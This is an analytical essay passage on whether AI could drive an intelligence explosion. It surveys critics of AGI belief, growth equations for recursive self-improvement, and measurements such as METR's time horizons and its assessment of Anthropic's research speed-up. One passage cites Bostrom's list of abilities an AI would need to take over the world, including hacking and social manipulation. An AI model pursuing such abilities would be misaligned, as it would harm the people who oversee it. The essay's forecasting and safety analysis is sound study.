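### Religion, conspiracy and inherited ideas

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) argues that belief in AGI works like a conspiracy theory because the idea is too vague to disprove, AGI's predicted arrival date keeps changing, and believers feel they have discovered a hidden truth that promises transcendence. Just Tech, a publication of the Social Science Research Council, compares warnings about AI to ancient prophecies of apocalypse and concludes that policymakers should be less concerned about them.

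Heaven's complaints about vagueness and moving dates are useful because readers can check them against particular people. They fit Musk very well, but they don't fit Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which he has kept for more than twenty years, or forecasters who publish their reasons each time they change a date.

The conclusion in Just Tech doesn't follow. An idea's resemblance to religion may explain its appeal, but whether AI can speed up AI research depends on the machines. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who has himself called the singularity a religion, gives two good examples in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). In 1945 physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. The fear was apocalyptic, but they settled the question by calculating how the nuclei would react. Alchemists hoped to turn base metals into gold for mystical reasons, and nuclear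 physicists can now do it.

Other critics look at where the idea came from. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements as the "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of these movements, which they trace to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Some of the language they found is extravagant. Globaia, a website that outlines the paper, repeats the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2010 prediction that people would develop "spacetime engineering" and scientific "future magic". Adam Becker, whose criticisms of Kurzweil concerned the evidence, also describes an "ideology of technological salvation" in which AI solves every other problem once people have made it safe.

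Much of this history is correct, though an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The Extropians' mailing list and the Singularity Summits helped shape the companies that now lead the field. We can infer much less from the link to eugenics about an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2024 and may never have heard of the Extropians.

The history of the idea matters when people cite the number of AI researchers who expect superintelligence. Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky developed most of these ideas long before today's models existed. If a thousand engineers got their expectations from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. Farrell also notes that the companies have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced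 AI can do, so outsiders have trouble correcting a shared mistake.

But he concedes that the visions may have helped create the technology. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, which helped start modern capitalism. Belief in AGI may similarly have persuaded people to fund models that would otherwise have looked like a terrible investment.

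### Inevitability as a political argument

In the late 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that executives gain power by presenting superintelligence as inevitable. On that view, the public can only hope that responsible companies build it first, and those companies need huge investment and little regulation. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan thinks they mean "you can't stop us". Meanwhile, governments neglect harms that already exist, such as software that sets the pace for warehouse workers and the trauma of people who view violent material to train AI filters.

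The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change and AGI might solve it for them. Anyone can justify almost any expense or harm this way, because the promised benefit is unlimited and nobody has to explain how it will come about.

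These are strong objections to the claim, which Vinge also made, that nobody can stop AI. The executives conceded that the pace was partly a matter of choice when they called for a slowdown in September 2026. But whether people can prevent a rapid takeoff is a separate question from whether one would happen if they didn't try. O'Sullivan seems to accept this, since he writes that his proposals for democratic control don't depend on whether AGI arrives.

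His essay also weakens the charge of hype. He says the prophecy fulfils itself by drawing money and researchers into the companies that make it. If so, the prophets may turn out to be right, even if their reasons were poor at the start. But money doesn't guarantee success. The AI Now Institute points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed even by its own standards after the US government spent about a billion dollars on it in the hope of general advances in AI.

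O'Sullivan is less convincing when he says that human-level AI always stays five to twenty years away. That describes many past forecasts well, but in recent ones the expected wait has shrunk by much more than the time that passed between them. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

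In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October 2026, Ball objects to how much authority the public gives to people inside the industry. The article followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic, who accused his employers of "gambling with our lives". Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people who build AI must know best. He argues that the industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand.

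He is right that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. But engineers who use AI in their research every day know something about how much it helps them. Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about the framing rather than the probabilities. Changing the framing might improve the public debate, but it wouldn't help estimate how likely a rapid takeoff is.

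### Do they believe it?

Altman and Musk worried about superintelligence in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, and many of their colleagues held such views when doing so hurt a scientist's reputation. Farrell thinks the great majority of people in this community are not unusually hypocritical, though he suspects founders find criticism hard to understand when understanding it would threaten their next funding round.

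More recent evidence comes from employees. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Few people would ask for this if they privately thought automated AI development was a fantasy. But signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues requires little sacrifice, so Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity.

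On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A company that cared only about sales would probably not do that while its rivals were so close. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and outsiders can't tell how much it lost by the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

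The financial evidence is harder to interpret. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. A company in this position badly needs investors to expect extraordinary growth. Later that month, Recht wrote in *The Reverent in the Right* (2026) that Anthropic's public share offering was about to make its staff enormously rich. But an executive who really expected AI to transform the economy would also sign such contracts, and one who secretly thought AI would soon stop improving would be taking a reckless risk by signing them.

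Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cites people's career moves as evidence. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. Giving up such a senior post suggests real confidence, but a successful start-up could also make its founders rich.

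Most of these people probably believe what they say, at least in outline, so their forecasts are unlikely to be lies, but they may still be wrong. Paul Ehrlich was sincere when he wrongly predicted mass famine. Sincere people can also choose flattering measurements without noticing, which is a particular problem when a company publishes figures about its own progress that outsiders can't reproduce.

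### Cegłowski's talk ten years later

Cegłowski gave his talk, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He thought intelligent people were especially vulnerable to the idea of superintelligence because they enjoy long chains of abstract reasoning and like to imagine that intelligence is the most powerful thing in the world. His "inside" arguments concern the technology, and his "outside" arguments concern the believers, whom he accused of grandiosity and of wanting to take over the world before a machine could. Writing for Yudkowsky's institute, Matthew Gray answered both kinds of argument in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

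AI has changed enough since then to test several of the inside arguments.

| What Cegłowski argued in 2016 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody can define general intelligence, so it may not be something one can maximise. | The definitions are still poor, but AI has improved on a very wide range of tests. |
| A trained network has no part that anyone can keep adjusting to make it better, short of retraining it on more data. | Models still need retraining, but AI now helps to write the training code and find better algorithms. |
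| AI would need a long childhood among people, perhaps lasting decades. | Wrong so far. Companies train new models in months, largely on text that already exists. |
| An intelligent machine might not want to improve itself. | This has mattered little, because companies give it the task. |
| People can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't build a safe self-improving machine. | The attack on Hugging Face supports him on security. |

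Recht, a computer scientist, wrote in November 2026 that every critique Cegłowski made of the "online AI hivemind" was still true. He reads Cegłowski as offering a diagnosis, rather than a forecast, of an industry that wants to gather resources and optimise everything. Bostrom's 2014 book lists six abilities an AI would need to take over the world, including hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity. Cegłowski joked that believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through this list themselves, and Recht says Anthropic now sells a machine designed to have the same abilities.

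Recht concedes that Cegłowski and the other critics he admires would not have expected AI to become so good at programming. This is a larger concession than he seems to think, because those critics did more than describe the industry's culture. Cegłowski also gave technical reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself, and AI's skill at programming undermines some of them. Recht calls such AI "Super Stack Overflow", after a website where programmers look up answers. That description might have been reasonable in 2024, but in 2026 AI solved open mathematical problems, whose answers nobody could have looked up.

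The same results count against the older claim that language models can only rearrange what people have written. The AI Now Institute repeated that claim in 2025 and cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That majority could still be right, because no AGI exists yet and developers have done more than scale up, most importantly by training models to reason at length before they answer.

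AI's successes have not refuted the critics' complaints about loose definitions, missed dates and concentrated power, because most of those complaints never depended on AI being weak. If a few companies do build machines that outperform people at most work, O'Sullivan will have even more reason to ask who controls them.

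## The equations of self-improvement

Executives who announce an intelligence explosion and critics who dismiss it seldom say how strong the feedback from self-improvement would have to be to cause one. Economists and forecasters have tried to work this out with an equation from growth economics. In his August 2026 paper, Ord sets out the standard version of the equation and argues that it makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is.

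### The feedback exponent

Let A stand for some measure of an AI system's capability. The standard equation assumes that the speed of improvement depends on how capable the system already is:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, k sets the overall pace, and r is the feedback exponent. Suppose the system becomes twice as capable. If r is 1, it then gains twice as much per month, so its percentage growth stays the same. If r is 2, it gains four times as much and its percentage growth doubles. If r is 0.5, it gains about 1.4 times as much and its percentage growth falls.

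The table gives the number of months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 135 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23.25 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The row for r = 2 shows the hyperbolic curve described earlier, which mathematically becomes infinite at month 24. When r is 0.5, progress never stops, but a 32-fold gain takes more than eleven years.

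Any r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, though the date may be far off. If r is 1.1, the first five doublings take about 52 months, compared with 60 for an ordinary exponential, and the curve reaches infinity after 15 years. With rough data, nobody could tell the two curves apart in the first few years.

### Jones's two brakes

To find out what r might be, economists usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces economic growth:

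dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β represent two effects that slow progress.

Researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, so β is greater than 0. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before.

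With a fixed number of researchers, A doesn't even grow exponentially in Jones's equation. He attributed the steady growth of modern economies to a steady increase in the number of researchers. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. In chipmaking, research effort rose eighteenfold (about four doublings) while the transistor count doubled 21 times, so the ratio is about five.

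Now suppose AI does the research. Let A be the AI's efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute a company devotes to research. Doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this equation reduces to the standard one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, r is 1.2 and doublings speed up. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.7 and they slow down.

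Several other reports use r for the ratio λ/β. Both measures have a threshold of 1, because each is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, Ord's exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Below, r always means Ord's exponent, and "returns ratio" means λ/β.

Ord points out that a model like this describes an explosion of labour, not really of intelligence, because it produces ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

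### Eth and Davidson's estimate

The best-known attempt to estimate the returns ratio for AI is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which includes training methods, data and the programs that developers build around a model. They held the stock of chips fixed to find out whether an explosion could happen without waiting for factories, not because they expected companies to stop buying chips.

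They defined the ratio as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. They measured software mostly from studies of how much less computation a program needs to reach the same result. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of people publishing in the field and got a ratio of 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4.

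| Field | Returns ratio (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data a program needs to learn a task) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. Eth and Davidson got it by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by the roughly 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

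They then adjusted for what the efficiency studies leave out. Techniques that developers apply after the main training might double the ratio, and so might new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. With these adjustments, their best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year. They put the chance of a software-only explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

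The adjustments, which are mostly informed guesses, affect the answer more than the data do. Each could double or halve the result. If duplication is ignored, a returns ratio of 0.5 gives an r of 0, or straight-line growth, and a ratio of 2 gives an r of 1.5, or hyperbolic growth. A range this wide gives little reason to favor either outcome, and the estimated probability of about one half reflects that.

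Even growth that fades out might be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson imagine that software doubles in the first month after full automation, because a company could use the chips that trained the AI to run huge numbers of copies of it, soon millions. If the returns ratio is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the first month, software improves 32-fold in about ten months, perhaps similar to the pace of AI progress when they wrote, but without any new chips. If the ratio is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and software becomes infinitely good in the equations within three months. They expect physical limits to stop it before then, but think those limits may be far above the level of the first fully automated systems.

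Full automation is a demanding assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage before it, when some research tasks still need people. Better technology lets AI do more research per chip and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. The paper assumes that the tasks are complements, so more work on one can't fully make up for too little on another. Cheaper AI labour is therefore of limited use until AI can take on more kinds of work. When it can, the gains are large. Eth and Davidson note that once AI handles 95 percent of the tasks, human researchers can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 percent.

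### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI researchers need compute to run experiments as well as copies of themselves. If a laboratory has only enough chips for ten large experiments, a million brilliant researchers may not learn much more than a thousand would.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, framed this objection in terms of a quantity they could estimate, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a delivery firm needs one driver for each van.

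The value of σ matters a lot when one input grows without limit. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 270-fold, and if σ is 1, about 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding even more researchers would never fully double it.

The condition for an explosion then depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ still has to be larger than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of the work has to be larger than β, so if labour's share is half, λ has to be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

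They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, looking at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed with the relative price of the two. Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, so the inputs were strong substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

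The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they were using it in place of labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labor.

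The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's own training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which seriously weakens the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over the years.

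The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to be large. Eth and Davidson argue that with better algorithms, experiments need less compute. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. They also note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that better algorithms also make the leading models more advanced, so the number of experiments at that level stays the same. A fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change their condition either. If experiments can be a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the next thousandfold increase in researchers still leaves them waiting for chips. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at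 learning from small experiments.

Fixed compute could also limit how useful new algorithms are. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements mostly helped very large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm does nothing until the company has more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to get larger. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for other kinds.

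METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic is evidence against perfect complements, as Davidson argued. But Anthropic was also adding chips, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips.

### Accelerating growth that never becomes infinite

Growth can keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, as with doublings that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Ord's first correction is that the standard equation rules this out only because it uses a power of A. Suppose each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number of them rises, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Then

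dA/dt = k × A × log(A)

With this formula, A might start at 2 and grow to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in equal steps of time, but it is finite on every date. Similarly, if some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as large after a year but would never reach a singularity.

Ord admits that few formulas fall between an exponential and a singularity in this way, but his second correction makes such growth much more common. Each round of self-improvement takes time, because an AI system has to help build a better one, which then has to be put to use. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. The standard equation leaves it out and treats self-improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately sped up the next.

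If the generation time never falls below some minimum, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are. Ord proves that a singularity occurs only if the generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total and capability rises without limit as the rounds continue.

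However much a system gains in each round of improvement, its score can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the rounds get shorter fast enough. A system that starts with a score of 2 and gains one point per round reaches infinity after 24 months if the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. A system that starts with the same score and squares it every three months has a score of 65,536 after a year and a 78-digit score after two years, but it never reaches infinity. The second system is more alarming for most of that time, so the absence of a mathematical singularity doesn't guarantee safety.

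Eth and Davidson had considered a similar problem, since training a leading model takes months. They suggested that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training and the rest to improve the model. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total stays under 20 months no matter how many runs there are. If each takes 25 percent less time, the total stays under eight months. Progress would be slower than if all the gains went into better models, and Davidson estimated that the need for training might make reaching superintelligence take up to three times as long.

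But generation times probably can't keep shrinking towards zero. Ord notes that the loops differ greatly in length. An AI can rewrite the program that controls how it uses its tools in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

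He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might have several phases. At first, progress is exponential at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Finally, it levels off near some ceiling.

Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. The first takes a year, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, but none can take less than a month. Without that minimum, capability would become infinite after four years, but with it, capability reaches about 4,000 times its starting level by then and doubles every month afterwards. The ceiling on capability might be anywhere. Ord warns against assuming that growth would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, because a lack of training data or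 the limits of neural networks could stop it much earlier.

Ord also finds that the choice of scale, which caused so much confusion about chess ratings, matters less for a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

### How strong the feedback must be

METR (2026) published a note on 22 July 2026 that avoids arguments about infinity and explains the reasoning behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on. METR mentions a third meaning of "recursive self-improvement" besides the broad and the fully automated ones, namely feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. It then sets the term aside and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself without growth in outside inputs.

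Because of diminishing returns, full automation alone doesn't guarantee such an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that companies have given to AI, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs.

They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

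return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

The first number is the returns ratio again, which they set at about 1 because estimates up to 2024 suggest that algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments all roughly tripled each year. For the third number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling a model's effective compute, whether with more chips or more efficient algorithms, adds about 4.5 points to its score.

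Nobody has measured the second number well. If the returns ratio is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency must also double research effort for the loop to break even. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to add about 15 percent to research effort. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. The true figure is probably even lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster programmers still have to wait for experiments.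 But 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming steadily more useful, so the latest models may have added more per point.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency, including improvements made after the main training, rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the returns ratio would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent estimate would exceed it. But the compute companies use to run AI researchers has recently grown very quickly. If research effort has grown faster than the paper assumes, the returns ratio is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun.

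Revenue could also strengthen the research loop. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the research loop, so together they could pass the threshold even if neither could alone. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

An acceleration could sustain itself for a while and then fade, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost the same, and AI is very good at improving one but can't improve the other. Even if the first part becomes free, training costs only halve. Or suppose AI is best at writing the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If those programs already use half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency.

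METR concludes that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. Ord warns that even if we could reliably measure the feedback today, it could later cross the threshold in either direction, so a result below the threshold would not rule out an explosion. He suggests also tracking whether the feedback is getting stronger and how far the generation time can fall, and thinks it might be worth requiring leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take.

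## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Researchers infer the strength of the feedback loop from how fast new models improve and how much faster the people who build them seem to work. No one measures it directly, and both kinds of data have serious gaps.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is usually given as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

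When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and combined the new estimates with the old ones for early models, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, or about seven months, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year. Recent progress has been faster. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 to 16 a year.

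This change of pace is poor evidence of self-improvement, because AI gave researchers little help in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, links the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies had only recently begun to spend heavily on this method. The essay predicted that the old pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of their compute. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown, though a trend fitted to data from 2024 onwards would be slow to show a recent one.

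Horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. The interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace, so the test could hardly have detected a change of pace over a few months. The horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the same model's horizon at 14 hours for 50 percent reliability and one hour for 80 percent.

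*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more relevant to full automation than another doubling on programming tasks, because a research department has to decide what is worth testing.

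### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of ability than METR's original tasks. According to Todd, it combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026. Its harder tests can keep it useful after models have mastered the easier ones. But its points have no natural unit, so a ten-point gain near the top of the scale may matter much more or much less to a researcher than the same gain near the bottom.

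Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures, including this index, and found that progress had sped up on three. The evidence came from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. This evidence can't show whether models are also improving faster at management, medicine or choosing research projects.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI, for released and unreleased models. Its Mythos Preview model, announced in April 2026, appeared to represent roughly six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the jump was more likely due to a fluke or an unusually large training run than to self-improvement, partly because AI's estimated help to researchers was too small to explain it.

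### Asking researchers how much AI helps

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on real tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. AI made the tasks take about 20 percent longer. The programmers had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent.

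METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, but METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These were probably people whom AI helped a lot, so the trial would have underestimated its benefit. We can therefore infer little about today's tools from the 2025 result, though it does show that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. Trials that could correct this error become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

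Anthropic nevertheless relied partly on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR objected that the survey had too few participants, too few answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

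The reported gains soon grew. The median Anthropic researcher said that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and the average estimate for Mythos Preview was four times. Taken literally, this means that the model helps as much as if every employee did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely. Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, which would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute.

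Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

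### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work but did not pay METR.

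METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the estimate.

METR's main public evidence was AECI scores, including those of unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date an unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. In the main analysis, scores rose about 29 points a year after October 2025, 1.9 times as fast as the roughly 15 points a year before. METR's overall judgement also rested on evidence it couldn't publish.

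| Calculation | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions and choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Changing the assumed spread of task difficulty can put the result anywhere in the second row's range, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The result for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's older models scored worse than they deserved, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025,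 which makes the change look larger.

A single big jump could produce some of the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. A LessWrong user redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. If that is right, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than the headline figure.

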